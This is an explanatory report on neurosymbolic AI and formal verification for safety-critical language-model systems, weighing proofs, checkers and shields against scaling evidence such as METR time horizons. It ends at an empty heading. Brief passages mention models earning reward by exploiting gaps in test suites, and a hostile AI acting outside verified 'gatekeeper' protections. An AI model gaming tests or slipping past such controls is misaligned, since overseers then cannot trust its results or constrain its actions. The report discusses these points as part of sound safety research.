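# Neurosymbolic methods and formal guarantees for safety-critical language-model systems, and whether scaling makes them unnecessary

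## Formal guarantees, neural networks and the ways of combining them

Neurosymbolic artificial intelligence combines neural networks, which learn patterns from data, with symbolic methods, which apply explicit rules by logic or search. One of its aims is to provide formal guarantees, which are proofs that a system obeys a precisely stated rule in every case that a mathematical description of the system covers. The field has become more important in practice because hospitals, banks and manufacturers now use large language models for work in which a rare error can kill someone or lose a great deal of money. Some researchers want a symbolic part in every such system, because logic can guarantee properties that a neural network alone cannot. Others favour neural-only scaling, expecting that larger models and more data, training and computing time per answer will make the networks reliable enough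 by themselves.

### What a language model computes

A language model works on tokens, which are words or pieces of words. From the tokens so far, the network calculates one probability for every token in its vocabulary, using billions of stored numbers (its parameters) that training has adjusted. Software then draws a token according to those probabilities, appends it to the text and runs the network again. The probability of a whole answer y₁…yₙ to a prompt x is therefore a product:

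P(y₁…yₙ | x) = P(y₁ | x) × P(y₂ | x, y₁) × … × P(yₙ | x, y₁…yₙ₋₁)

An answer is a sample from this distribution over texts, so the same question can produce different answers. Operators can make the output repeatable by always taking the most probable token, but the output can still be wrong. Training makes good continuations likely but does not rule out bad ones, because the last step of the calculation gives every token a probability above zero.

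### One rule, stated and proved

Consider a hospital rule: no full dose of drug D in severe kidney impairment. Before a machine can reason about the rule, someone has to write it as a specification, a precise statement in a formal language of what a system must or must not do. Let r be the patient's kidney filtration rate and d the dose in milligrams, and suppose that the hospital counts a rate below 30 as severe and 100 mg as the full dose. A first attempt might read:

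r < 30 ⇒ d < 100

The arrow means "if … then". This formula permits a dose of 99 mg, which no doctor wants, so a better version limits d to the reduced dose: r < 30 ⇒ d ≤ 50. A system that never prescribes drug D also satisfies this version, and whether that is acceptable is a medical question.

A proof also needs a model, which here means a mathematical description of the system, not a language model. Suppose a dosing program has two lines: if r is below 30, set d to 50 mg; otherwise, set d to 100 mg. The model consists of those two lines and the assumption that the computer runs them as written. If r is below 30, then d is 50 and the specification holds. If r is 30 or more, the specification imposes no limit. These cases cover every possible value of r, so the specification always holds, and we can establish this without testing individual values.

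An SMT solver does this kind of work automatically. It decides whether logical formulas with numbers and other data types can be true together, and engineers usually use it to look for a violation. Here, the engineer enters the program and the negation of the specification, r < 30 and d > 50. If no values of r and d satisfy both, the solver returns "unsatisfiable", which amounts to a proof that the program meets the specification. If the programmer had typed 25 instead of 30, the solver would have returned a counterexample such as r = 27, d = 100.

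The reversal is easy to get wrong. In a paper in Nerode and Liu's (2024) workshop volume, *Integrating Reasoning Systems for Trustworthy AI*, the computer scientist Henry Kautz connected OpenAI's GPT-4 to a satisfiability solver, which is simpler than an SMT solver and handles only true and false. In his puzzle, Jack is looking at Anne, and Anne is looking at George. Jack is married, George is not, and Anne's status is unknown. The question is whether a married person is looking at an unmarried one. GPT-4 first entered the conclusion itself, which tests only whether it could be true. After Kautz explained that the formula should contain the negated conclusion, the solver returned "unsatisfiable", so the conclusion follows whether or not Anne is married.

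Automatic solvers cannot prove some claims. For example, a rule about every sequence of prescriptions, however long, may need a proof by induction that no solver finds unaided. Proof assistants such as Lean and Rocq can be used for these claims. A person or a language model writes the proof, and a small trusted core of the software checks every step, so correctness does not depend on who or what wrote it. AlphaProof, a Google DeepMind system for mathematics, relies on this checking. *The RAIL Principles for Neurosymbolic AI* (Chiatti, Cochez and colleagues, 2026) observes that Lean guarantees AlphaProof's proofs even though the system cannot explain why its network proposed a given intermediate step.

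### Ten thousand tests and one proof

Suppose a language model now writes the prescriptions, and the hospital tests it on 10,000 test patients with severe kidney impairment and finds no violations. If the true failure rate is p and the tests are independent, the chance of finding no violations is (1 − p)^10,000, which falls below 5 percent once p exceeds about 0.0003. The hospital can therefore claim, with 95 percent confidence, a failure rate under about 3 in 10,000. A million such prescriptions could still include about 300 overdoses. This bound holds only for patients and records like those in the test. It no longer applies under distribution shift, when the inputs a system receives in use differ from those it was tested on.

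The proof about the two-line program instead shows that, under certain assumptions, the program does not fail for any input in a given set. It gives no failure rate and does not depend on which patients turn up. Its weakness is its assumptions. If a laboratory reports the filtration rate in a different unit, the proof remains valid, but the patient may still receive the full dose. Marra, Genevès and colleagues (2026) argue more generally in *Challenges, Opportunities, and Misconceptions in Neurosymbolic AI* that a guarantee covers the user's real requirement only if the specification captures that requirement faithfully and the system's computations respect what the symbols mean. There is good reason to run a trial on real hospital records as well, since it might well expose the wrong unit, which a proof that takes the recorded value as given cannot do.

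Nobody can prove that a large language model follows a rule about prescriptions, as they can for the two-line program. Methods for proving properties of neural networks exist, but Chiatti and colleagues say they often depend on simplified assumptions or heavy computation. Most designs for language models therefore rely on proofs about a smaller component beside the network, typically a checker.

### Sound checkers and complete checkers

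Barua (2026), in *Neuro-Symbolic AI*, defines the two classical virtues of a reasoning program as soundness, which means it draws no false conclusions, and completeness, which means it can derive all the true ones. For a prescription checker, soundness means that everything it approves obeys the rule, and completeness means that it approves everything that obeys the rule. A checker that refuses every prescription is sound but useless. A more realistic one might block drug D whenever the kidney value is missing from the record, which keeps it sound but denies the drug to some patients who could safely have had it.

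For arithmetic as simple as the dosing rule, a solver can be both sound and complete. For logics rich enough to describe arbitrary programs, no checker that always finishes can be both sound and complete, and solvers sometimes return "unknown" or run out of time. A cautious design treats "unknown" as a refusal.

Some papers report a "soundness rate" of, say, 99 percent. This is a frequency measured on a test set, like the result for the 10,000 test patients, whereas soundness in the logical sense allows no exceptions.

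### Four places for the symbolic part

Marra and colleagues distinguish between encouraging compliance and enforcing it. Rewards and penalties in training only encourage compliance, because a violation can be offset by some other gain. A separate layer can enforce compliance by checking, restricting, repairing or rejecting what the network proposes. The symbolic part can sit in four places, and training is the only one where it encourages compliance rather than enforcing it.

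**Checking outputs.** The language model writes freely, and a program then extracts the drug, dose and kidney value from the draft, evaluates the formula and blocks the draft if it violates the formula. A check that approves, blocks or corrects a language model's inputs or outputs is commonly called a guardrail, although many guardrails are neural classifiers and provide no formal guarantee. A sound symbolic checker is guaranteed to block any output whose extracted values violate the specification. The check can still fail if the extraction is wrong, and this risk is greater when the system depends on autoformalization, in which a language model translates ordinary language into formal logic.

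One way to combine formal rules with a neural network is to add a penalty for rule violations to the training loss. Designers often compute this penalty with differentiable logic, which represents truth values as real numbers so that training can use their gradients. The penalty makes violations rarer but does not guarantee that the network will follow the rules on any future input. The method adds little computation, because approximate signals are enough for training and the finished network needs no extra step when it runs. Some designers instead guarantee a requirement by building it into the network's architecture, for instance with a final layer that cannot produce a dose outside a fixed range.

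**Restricting generation.** Before each token is sampled, a program sets to zero the probability of every token that would break a given grammar, then rescales the rest. For example, if an electronic order form already reads "severe" in the kidney field, the grammar might allow only 0, 25 or 50 in the dose field. Every finished output is guaranteed to fit the grammar, but this does not guarantee that 25 mg is the right dose for the patient.

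**Guarding actions.** When the system acts on the world, for example by adjusting an infusion pump, a shield checks each proposed action against the specification and replaces unsafe ones before the pump carries them out. The shield needs a model of how the patient's blood level responds, because a dose that looks harmless now may leave no safe option an hour later. If that model and the sensor readings are accurate, a shield can guarantee that the system never enters an unsafe state. Marra and colleagues add that uncertainty may limit designers to probabilistic guarantees, and that looking further ahead can require substantially more computation. Shields can also stop a learning system from trying dangerous actions during training.

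Designers can use several of these at once, but guarantees about each component do not automatically guarantee anything about the whole system. Marra and colleagues describe when they do as an open research question. Where full certification is not feasible, they suggest bounds on the probability of failure, certificates for individual parts, or guarantees that hold only under specified operating conditions.

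### An old field and a disputed word

The combination of neural networks and symbolic logic is about as old as neural networks themselves. Warren McCulloch and Walter Pitts presented their 1943 model of the neuron as a logical calculus. Symbolic AI then developed separately, through theorem provers and the 1970s programming language Prolog, until it ran into what Barua calls the "knowledge engineering bottleneck", the labour of writing human knowledge down by hand. KBANN, a 1994 system, inserted rules into a neural network and extracted them again after training, and a regular workshop series began in 2005. Kautz later sorted the field's designs into six types by how closely they integrate the two approaches. The loosest type is an ordinary network with symbols as input and output. The next includes AlphaGo, the Go-playing program in which a search procedure calls a neural network. The most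 integrated type is a network that reasons symbolically within itself. According to *Neurosymbolic Human-AI Collaboration* (2026), Kautz said no existing system had achieved this.

Every language model would count as neurosymbolic under the loosest of Kautz's types, but few researchers accept that. In *Neurosymbolic AI*, d'Avila Garcez (2025) explicitly rejects it because having symbols as input and output is not enough. Researchers still disagree about whether a language model that calls a solver or runs code is a neurosymbolic system or a neural system using a tool.

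De Smet and De Raedt (2025), in *Defining neurosymbolic AI*, take what they call the original and stricter view, in which learning and logic share one mathematical framework. In their definition, a neural network assigns a weight to each possible assignment of true and false, the logic selects the assignments that satisfy a formula, and inference adds up the selected weights. For example, a network might give "severe impairment" a probability of 0.9 and, independently, "full dose" a probability of 0.2. Only the assignment in which both are true breaks the dosing rule, and its weight is 0.9 × 0.2 = 0.18, so the rule holds with probability 0.82. A solver that receives a finished formula from a language model does not compute such a probability, because the model's uncertainty never enters the logic. *Neuro-symbolic AI for Predictive Maintenance (PdM)* (2026) likewise reserves "neurosymbolic"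 for a single, tightly coupled architecture, which it contrasts with "hybrid" systems.

Other researchers use "neurosymbolic" more broadly. Chiatti and colleagues analyse tool-using language models as neurosymbolic, and *LINC* (2023) applies the term to a language model that doesn't choose when to call a logic prover, because its translations always go to one. Kautz's University of Virginia research page, *Neurosymbolic Reasoning*, describes the whole subject as giving language models the ability to use formal reasoning tools. In his demonstration, in the volume by Nerode and Liu, GPT-4 had to match three owners and three pets to three houses. Working alone, it found two arrangements, one of them correct, but chose the one that broke a clue. When it could write the clues as a formula and pass them to a solver, it returned the right answer.

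The camps disagree less than their definitions suggest. De Smet and De Raedt take their strict wording from an earlier article by d'Avila Garcez and Luís Lamb. But d'Avila Garcez now accepts that a language model and its code are together neurosymbolic if the code manipulates symbols, and he keeps the terms "integration" and "hybrid" to distinguish the two designs. The 2026 survey *Neuro-Symbolic Artificial Intelligence* criticizes frequent misuse of the label but still applies it to any approach that integrates a network with solvers, logical rules or similar structures.

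When a leading model writes a short program to get a sum right, the broad usage of "neurosymbolic" counts the result as a neurosymbolic success, while the strict usage lets advocates of scaling claim it. The broad usage is more practical for questions of safety, where it matters whether something other than the network checks or computes the result. In this report, a neurosymbolic system is therefore any system that combines a neural network with explicit symbols and rules, and uses logic, search or a solver to process them. This includes a language model that calls an SMT solver, whether a fixed pipeline makes the call or the model decides to. It also includes a model that runs code, if the code carries out logic or search or tests a stated rule, but a script that draws a chart does not count.

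Calling a system neurosymbolic does not guarantee that it is reliable. Its language model can skip the solver or give it the wrong formula. Bembenek (2025) argues in *Current Practices for Building LLM-Powered Reasoning Tools Are Ad Hoc* that the usual ways of combining language models with symbolic algorithms lose the strong guarantees the algorithms have on their own.

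## The case for pairing language models with formal verification

The argument for adding formal proofs to language models starts with how tightly testing can bound a failure rate. If n independent trials produce no failure, the 95 percent upper bound on the failure rate p is about 3/n. The hospital's bound of 3 in 10,000 is an example. The rule comes from setting (1 − p)^n equal to 0.05 and taking logarithms, since ln 0.05 is about −3 and ln(1 − p) is about −p when p is small.

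Aviation regulators require that a catastrophic failure of an aircraft system occur no more than about once in a billion flight hours. To support that figure by testing alone, engineers would need about 3 billion hours without a failure, or some 340,000 years. Running a thousand copies in parallel would still take 340 years. A single failure raises the requirement to about 4.7 billion hours, and if the engineers repair the fault, they should strictly restart the count because the program has changed.

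In 1993, Ricky Butler and George Finelli concluded in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software* that statistical testing could not establish the very low failure rates required of such software. Running several separately written versions together did not solve the problem, because nobody could show that the versions fail independently. Bev Littlewood and Lorenzo Strigini reached a similar conclusion that year in *Validation of Ultrahigh Dependability for Software-Based Systems*. They reasoned that someone who starts with no strong opinion about a program and sees it run for t hours without failure should give it only about an even chance of running another t hours without failure.

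Language models have one advantage over aircraft here, since a large service can collect billions of answers fairly quickly, but someone has to judge those answers. At one minute each, judging 3 billion would take about 25,000 person-years. A second model could do the judging, but its own error rate would limit how low a failure rate the test could establish. The argument is much weaker for modest targets, because a large but not unusual trial of 30,000 judged cases without a failure supports a failure rate of 1 in 10,000.

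Distribution shift can invalidate test results even when the reliability target is modest. Suppose the prescribing model fails only for patients with an unusual combination of illnesses, found in 1 patient in 100,000. A test on 10,000 patients has a 90 percent chance of missing the problem. If a specialist clinic then installs the model, and 1 in 100 of its patients has the combination, 1 percent of the model's prescriptions there will be wrong, more than thirty times the bound from the test. An attacker who searches for bad inputs can cause an even higher failure rate. A proof that covers every permitted input still holds in both cases.

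### Errors in long chains of reasoning

D'Avila Garcez also argues that small errors can build up because a language model feeds each output back in as input. If each step of an argument is right with probability 0.999 and any mistake ruins the result, a thousand-step argument is right with probability 0.999^1000, or about 0.37. He thinks chain-of-thought reasoning, in which the model writes out intermediate steps, does not fix this, and that a model may solve one problem today "only to fail at a very similar reasoning task tomorrow". Logical rules such as "A implies B" and "B implies C" can form a chain of any length without the logic itself introducing an error. They also extend beyond the examples, so once a system has the rule that "taller than" carries over from one tower of blocks to the next, the rule holds for towers of any height.

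Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist and prominent critic of neural-only scaling, made a similar argument in *The Next Decade in AI* (2020). He wrote that much useful knowledge is abstract and that symbol manipulation is the only known mechanism for handling such knowledge reliably. He proposed combining symbol manipulation with neural networks and supported his case with experiments in which models failed on unfamiliar problems.

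A model that checks and corrects its own steps, however, will do better than the multiplication suggests. Logic also guarantees a true conclusion only if the premises are true. Ten rules that each hold for 99 percent of patients could together give a wrong conclusion for as many as 10 percent, so d'Avila Garcez goes too far in claiming that even an approximate set of rules eliminates the accumulation of errors.

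He also wants to extract the rules from trained networks, which he calls "a daunting task, if not impossible" for large language models. It has worked on a small scale. In *Provably Safe AI*, the physicist Max Tegmark described an automated method that turned what a small network had learned about addition into a Python program. His group then proved, in the verification language Dafny, that the program adds all numbers correctly, including those outside the training set. Tegmark called it a toy example. Addition also has an undisputed specification, unlike most work in medicine and banking.

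### World model, specification and verifier

David Dalrymple, Joar Skalse, Yoshua Bengio and colleagues set out a general design with three parts in *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (2024). A world model describes mathematically how the AI system affects its surroundings, and must cover every consequence that matters for safety. A specification states mathematically which effects are acceptable. A verifier must produce an auditable proof that the system meets the specification if the world model is right.

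Take the infusion pump again. Every hour a language model reads the nurses' notes and proposes a dose of u milligrams. Let x be the amount of the drug in the patient's body just after a dose. During the next hour the body eliminates a fraction k of it, and then the pump adds the next dose:

x(next) = (1 − k) × x + u

Suppose pharmacologists have found that k lies between 0.1 and 0.3. The equation and this range are the world model, and the specification is that x never exceeds 100 mg. The verifier uses the worst case, k = 0.1. If x is at most 100 and u is at most 10, then x(next) is at most 0.9 × 100 + 10 = 100. A patient who starts at or below 100 mg therefore stays there as long as no dose exceeds 10 mg. The only check on the language model is whether u ≤ 10, and the proof holds regardless of the model's input or how the model processes it.

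Real systems rarely allow such a short proof, so Dalrymple and colleagues let each part be more or less rigorous. The world model may be a learned simulator that nobody can inspect, a causal model that experts have audited, or, at its most ambitious, a model proven to follow from physical laws. Verification ranges from hand-picked tests, to automated searches for failures, to a proof that puts a numerical bound on the probability of harm. The bound is important because few facts about patients are as definite as the range assumed for k.

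### Checking and combining proofs

A hospital that buys a tested model has to trust the seller's choice of test cases or repeat the testing. If the seller supplies a formal proof, the hospital or a regulator can run the proof checker themselves, without having to trust the seller or whatever AI system wrote the proof. They still have to read the specification and the world model, but these can be far shorter than the system they describe.

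Proofs can also be combined. Chiatti and colleagues point out that industrial AI products usually consist of modules that engineers have built and tuned separately. Errors pass from one module to the next, and nobody can guarantee how the whole product will behave. Testing every combination is impractical, because ten modules with ten relevant states each have 10 billion combinations. Formal methods instead give each module a contract, which states what the module guarantees if its inputs meet certain conditions. For example, a record reader might guarantee that it reports the correct kidney value in the agreed unit, a dosing program that its dose is safe if that value is correct, and a pump that it delivers no more than the dose it receives. Together, these contracts guarantee that the patient gets no more than a safe dose, provided each module guarantees exactly what the next one assumes.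 If the record reader rounded 29.6 up to 30, this guarantee would fail, because the dosing program would prescribe the full dose. Chip designers commonly prove smaller parts of a design correct and still run randomized simulations of the larger design.

Byron Cook, who leads the automated reasoning group at Amazon Web Services, applies the same idea to agents, which are AI systems that take actions on their own. In a January 2026 interview with El Español, *El futuro de la inteligencia artificial es neurosimbólico, no estadístico*, he argued that probability is not good enough when an agent moves money or runs critical infrastructure. He said a reasoning tool can use rules about what each agent may do to work out which bad outcomes the whole group cannot cause. Amazon sells checks based on automated reasoning, so he has a commercial interest in the argument. But he also acknowledged that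 every proof depends on axioms people have to take as true, and that ordinary language is hard to turn into logic because it is ambiguous. He said deciding what to prove has always been by far the hardest part, although he finds language models surprisingly good at drafting specifications from documents.

Cook also joined the discussions at the November 2025 seminar in Dagstuhl, a German computer science centre, that led to the paper by Chiatti and colleagues. The paper places AI systems on a scale for each of the four principles its title refers to: reasoning, assurances, interfacing and learning (RAIL).

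| Principle | One end of the scale | Other end |
|---|---|---|
| Reasoning | implicit pattern matching | formal logic |
| Assurances | external validation needed | verified by design |
| Interfacing | vectors inside a network | symbols with exact meanings |
| Learning | none | continual exchange between network and rules |

The main claim is that the first two scales rise together, so stronger assurances require more explicit reasoning. AlphaGo follows the rules of Go but cannot prove that a move is good, whereas AlphaProof proves its results in Lean. However, purely symbolic representations can interfere with gradient-based learning. The paper proposes RAIL as an evaluation standard, but the scales are qualitative, and it does not measure whether systems further along them fail less often. It also acknowledges that companies already build working products without formal neurosymbolic methods.

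### ARIA's programme in 2026

The largest practical commitment described here is *Safeguarded AI*, a £59 million programme at the Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA), a British government funder of high-risk research. The programme began in 2024 under Dalrymple. The original plan was to show that advanced AI could do valuable work in safety-critical fields under mathematical guarantees. Dalrymple hoped this would build agreement that powerful AI should act only through a "gatekeeper", a system that lets through only what it can verify.

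In November 2025 ARIA cancelled the part of the programme that would have paid a dedicated team to develop machine learning for it. In ARIA's *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (2025), Dalrymple explained that he would probably have chosen none of the applicants, because he now expected general models to gain many of the necessary abilities anyway. ARIA moved the £18 million to open-source tools for modelling and proof. It later dropped a second round of projects on physical systems and made cybersecurity the first application, though existing projects, including one on pharmaceutical supply chains, were to run to their planned end.

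Nora Ammann has since taken over as director, with Dalrymple as an adviser. Ammann wrote in *Safeguarded AI*, the programme's revised thesis of May 2026, that the tools were fully funded and some of the money for applications was still unallocated. The programme is due to finish at the end of 2027. A call for teams to verify or attack security-critical components ran until 1 July 2026. Ammann no longer expects timely international agreement on gatekeepers.

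Her precedent is HACMS, a programme of the American defence research agency DARPA. Its verified components, such as the operating-system core seL4, withstood sustained attacks by testers on real systems, including a manned helicopter. But the effort needed for proofs grew too quickly with the size of the system, and ARIA is betting that AI can now do most of that work. Dalrymple also sees a use for proof checkers in training. A model can sometimes earn a reward by exploiting gaps in a set of tests, but a checker is much harder to fool because it accepts only a proof that covers all cases.

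This history partly supports advocates of scaling. Dalrymple gave up on specialised models because general ones improved faster than he had expected. But he still wants a separate checker, and better models make it more useful because they can write more of the proofs. The move to cybersecurity also brings the programme into a field where the world model consists largely of other software, which is easier to describe exactly than a patient or a power grid. ARIA gives different reasons for the move, citing the urgency of AI-driven attacks and how quickly results come back.

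### The world-model objection

Andrew Dickson's essay *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety*, published in August 2024, criticizes the idea at this point. He argues that physics, chemistry and biology have nothing like complete symbolic rules, and that even with such rules nobody could collect accurate enough data about the starting conditions. He concludes that proofs can cover at best "rough approximations" of how AI systems behave in the physical world, and only over short periods. With the pump, for example, if a patient eliminated 5 percent of the drug per hour, rather than at least 10, the amount in their body would drift towards 200 mg, twice the limit, even though every dose passed the check.

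Steve Omohundro, a co-author of *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI*, replied in the LessWrong discussion of Dickson's essay that engineers don't need to verify arbitrary systems because they can design new ones so that proofs are possible. He gave the example of bridges, where engineers have precise design rules, tables of materials and a good idea of where their equations stop working, and Lean could prove that a particular design follows the rules. This is a good reply for bridges, but such a proof shows only that the design follows the rules. Engineers are confident that the bridge will stand because they have long experience with those rules, and no one has comparable experience with the effects of an AI agent on a company or a town.

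Omohundro answers the question of time better with the example of a weight on an ideal spring. Its total energy is constant, so its position stays within fixed limits forever, and we can know this without simulating the motion. The pump proof is the same kind of argument and has no time limit either. Another participant thought it highly unlikely that such simple laws exist for complex minds built from neural networks. Omohundro agreed that their behaviour would be hard to predict in detail, but proposed putting constraints around them and proving that they stay inside.

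He also argued that known physics already covers everything in ordinary life. That may be true, but it doesn't help much with verification, which needs usable models of pumps and patients. People build those models from measurements and approximations. As one critic replied, a person who knew only quantum field theory could not predict how water freezes under pressure.

Side effects are harder to rule out. One participant accepted that engineers can prove that a program never overflows its memory or never runs two motors against each other, but asked how they could prove that it never sends a series of innocent-looking requests that triggers an unknown bug in someone else's database server. The proof would need a model of every server the program might reach. Side effects in biology are even harder to rule out. In *Formal Verification is Overrated*, Zac Hatfield-Dodds compares what some proposals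 require to a thousand years of progress in microbiology. In the discussion, Omohundro aimed only to protect software, cryptography and hardware against specified kinds of attack. His critics thought this useful but incomplete, since a hostile AI could act outside the protected systems.

Young makes a more theoretical objection in *On the Computational, Informational, and Physical Foundations for AI Safety*, arguing that safety through specifications has limits in principle. One of his results is that even simplified forms of "semantic self-verification" are NP-complete, which means that no known method solves every case quickly. But NP-complete problems can still be practical to solve. Engineers routinely use satisfiability solvers on large true-or-false problems, which are also NP-complete.

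Dickson also predicted that AI would not greatly help formal verification until it was too late. That prediction already looks doubtful for writing proofs, and ARIA changed its plans because the models had improved so quickly. His point about world models is stronger, because being good at proofs does not enable a system to deduce how fast a particular patient eliminates a drug.

### Where the risk goes

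The probability of harm obeys a simple inequality:

P(harm) ≤ P(some assumption is false) + P(harm, if all the assumptions are true)

A complete proof reduces the last term to zero but leaves the first unchanged. If 1 patient in 1,000 eliminates less than 10 percent of the drug per hour, the pump's proof supports a claim of only 1 in 1,000, however carefully Lean has checked it. To show by sampling alone that fewer than 1 patient in a billion eliminates the drug that slowly, researchers would again need about 3 billion patients. Formal verification therefore cannot establish one-in-a-billion safety without other evidence for its assumptions, such as well-tested physical theory. Ammann recognizes that as proofs grow, trust depends increasingly on the specifications and assumptions, which people have to audit.

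Moving the risk from the model's behaviour to an assumption is still a gain when the assumption is easier to investigate. A laboratory can measure how fast a patient eliminates a drug, but nobody can list everything a language model might do with a nurse's note. One good study of the drug also remains useful for every later version of the model, while a test of the model itself loses much of its value with each update. During treatment, staff can check the assumption by taking blood samples, and stop the pump if the drug level is higher than the equation allows. Ammann's planned tools include this sort of monitoring.

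This approach also has drawbacks. If a hundred hospitals rely on the same wrong constant, they all have the same fault, and a formal certificate may make their staff slower to suspect it. Sometimes the assumption is also as hard to establish as the original claim. To prove that a chatbot's open-ended medical advice harms nobody, engineers would need a model of how each patient would understand and act on it. Nobody has such a model, so a hospital would learn more from a careful trial than from a proof based on a guessed model.

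## The case that scaling neural systems is enough

Advocates of neural-only scaling argue that most uses of language models don't require evidence of a failure rate as low as one in a billion, which few of them would claim tests can provide. They also argue that the history of AI favours general learning methods over hand-built structure. They usually start with a short essay by Sutton, a pioneer of reinforcement learning. *The Bitter Lesson* (Sutton, 2019) concluded from 70 years of research that methods which exploit growing computing power win in the end, and by a large margin. In 1997 a program using massive search beat the world chess champion while most computer-chess researchers were still trying to encode human understanding of the game. The same pattern appeared in Go twenty years later, and statistical methods displaced hand-built knowledge in speech recognition and computer vision.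 Each time, building in knowledge helped at first, but then progress levelled off.

The essay is about performance, and none of its examples required an error rate below a stated limit. The chess and Go programs also searched explicit positions under exact rules that programmers wrote. Such search is a symbolic method, so the history is evidence against hand-written expertise more than against symbolic methods.

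People draw three conclusions from this history: that error rates will fall to the level each use needs, that large models will learn the rules a hand-built logic would supply, and that a general model will call a formal checker on its own where one helps. Someone can accept one and reject another, as Dalrymple does when he relies on general models but keeps a separate checker.

### How rare errors need to be

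The best argument about error rates compares models with people. A 2009 study by Tim Dornan and colleagues for Britain's General Medical Council found errors in about 9 percent of hospital medication orders, though staff caught nearly all the errors before they reached a patient. A model that erred in 1 order in 1,000 would be a large improvement, and a trial of 3,000 orders without a failure would support that figure. Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, said in May 2025 that he suspected models already make things up less often than people do, though in more surprising ways. Pharmacists know which mistakes doctors tend to make, and they may not look for the more surprising ones a model makes.

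The rate at which errors fall is harder to determine. In *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models* (2020), Jared Kaplan and colleagues at OpenAI found that a model's loss, which measures how badly it predicts the next token, shrinks in proportion to the amount of computation used in training, raised to the power of about −0.05. At that rate, halving the loss would take about a million times more computation. But part of the loss comes from the unpredictability of text itself, and errors on a particular task can fall much faster than the loss does, so advocates of scaling usually cite measurements on tasks.

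### METR's task horizons

The best-known measurements come from METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains the method. METR estimates how long a human expert needs for each of more than a hundred software tasks, runs the model on all of them, and fits a curve for the chance of success on a task of length t:

P(success) = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^b)

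Here h is the task length at which the model succeeds half the time, which METR calls the 50% horizon, and b sets how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. The 80% horizon is the task length at which the same curve gives an 80% success rate.

The Decoder's *METR says it can barely measure Claude Mythos* reports that METR estimated a 50% horizon of at least 16 hours for an early version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview, with a 95% interval of 8.5 to 55 hours. Blockchain News' *Claude Mythos hits 3 hour METR horizon* gives the 80% horizon as 3 hours and 6 minutes, while Naam's *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* puts it at 4 hours. By these estimates, requiring 80% success instead of 50% shortens the task length by a factor of four or five.

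METR (2026) estimated that the 50% horizon doubled about every seven months from 2019 to 2025. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, November 2026) reports results from a suite with longer and more open-ended tasks. *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) reports that the horizon now doubles about every 3.6 months and that the best models finish tasks that take a person a working week, although most of the human times in the new suite are estimates. METR expects horizons at higher success rates to follow a similar trend, because the 50% and 80% trends are so similar.

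If that expectation holds, scaling could in theory reduce error rates to very low levels. Horizons of 16 hours and 3 hours 6 minutes give a b of about 0.85, so each doubling of the horizon cuts the odds of failure on a given task by about 44 percent. A task that fails 1 time in 100 today would fail 1 time in a million after about 16 doublings, or roughly five years at the recent pace.

But nobody has measured the part of the curve this calculation uses. METR makes about 1,000 runs per model, six on each task. Even if every run succeeded and all were independent, the 95 percent upper bound on the failure rate would be 3 in 1,000. Getting that bound down to one in a million would take 3 million runs. Faulty graders also limit the measurement. If 1 task in 200 had one, a perfect model would score 99.5 percent. METR gives similar reasons for not reporting a 99 percent horizon. Measuring one would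 require many more tasks, and very short ones, and any broken tasks would heavily affect the result.

The fitted curve is a poor guide to rare errors. Extrapolating it gives Mythos Preview a horizon of about 4 minutes at 99% reliability and 5 milliseconds at one failure in a million, which is too short for any real task. The shape of the curve is doubtful even for ordinary short tasks. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, refitted the data for 228 tasks and 26 AI systems without assuming that difficulty rises steadily with the logarithm of human time. Difficulty for the AI systems hardly changed across tasks that take humans between 2 and 30 minutes, so giving a model shorter tasks within that range may barely improve its reliability.

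Failures also cluster on particular tasks. On tasks that take a person between 90 minutes and 3 hours, METR found that GPT-5 always succeeded on about a third, always failed on about a third, and had mixed results on the rest. If a model fails every time on some kinds of task, the overall error rate can't fall below those tasks' share of the work until a new model can do them.

Real work is harder than the tests. Witkin's *Against the METR graph* points out that software scores every test task automatically and that very few tasks penalize mistakes, which is a serious limitation for anyone interested in safety. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) reports that its agents' estimated success on research tasks of two to four hours rose from 23 to 46 percent between March and October 2026, and on tasks of four to eight hours from 13 to 35 percent. The company cautions, according to Infobae's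 *OpenAI reveló que sus agentes de inteligencia artificial ya completan casi la* (2026), that part of the rise may reflect changes in which tasks researchers delegate. From the same kind of data, Naam calculates 80% horizons of about 16 minutes at OpenAI, after adjusting for ambiguous requests and faulty tools, and 9 minutes at Google. These horizons are low, but they come from difficult research work. A hospital can learn little from them, or from the 16-hour figure, about how often a model will get a one-minute prescription wrong.

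### Learning rules from data

The claim that models will learn the rules for themselves rests on the failure of symbolic AI, which stalled because people could not write down enough knowledge. Sutton thinks they never will, since the contents of minds are "tremendously, irredeemably complex", and he would build in only the methods for discovering such knowledge. Yoshua Bengio, Yann LeCun and Geoffrey Hinton took a similar position in *Deep Learning for AI* (2021), which based reasoning on learned patterns of neural activity instead of hand-designed symbols. Bengio has since co-written *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI*, so he evidently does not think that learning makes verification pointless.

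Small neural networks sometimes learn a rule instead of memorizing examples. *Progress Measures for Grokking via Mechanistic Interpretability* (Nanda et al., 2023) describes a network trained on 30 percent of the possible sums in addition modulo 113, which works like arithmetic on a clock with 113 hours. For a long time the network got only those sums right, but with further training it became almost perfect on the rest. The researchers examined the network's internals and found that it added numbers using sines, cosines and a trigonometric identity, a method nobody had programmed into it.

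In medicine, learning is the better way to acquire most of what a prescriber knows, such as what a nurse means by "off his food since Tuesday". A safety rule is different because people decide it rather than discover it. If the hospital lowers the limit for drug D from 50 to 40 mg, its records still contain thousands of prescriptions for 50 mg. A solver applies the new limit as soon as someone edits the formula. A language model can read the new limit in its instructions and will probably follow it, but its training biases it toward the old one. Sutton himself describes what search and learning find as "good approximations", which are enough for understanding nurses' notes but may not be enough for enforcing a dose limit.

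### Olympiad mathematics

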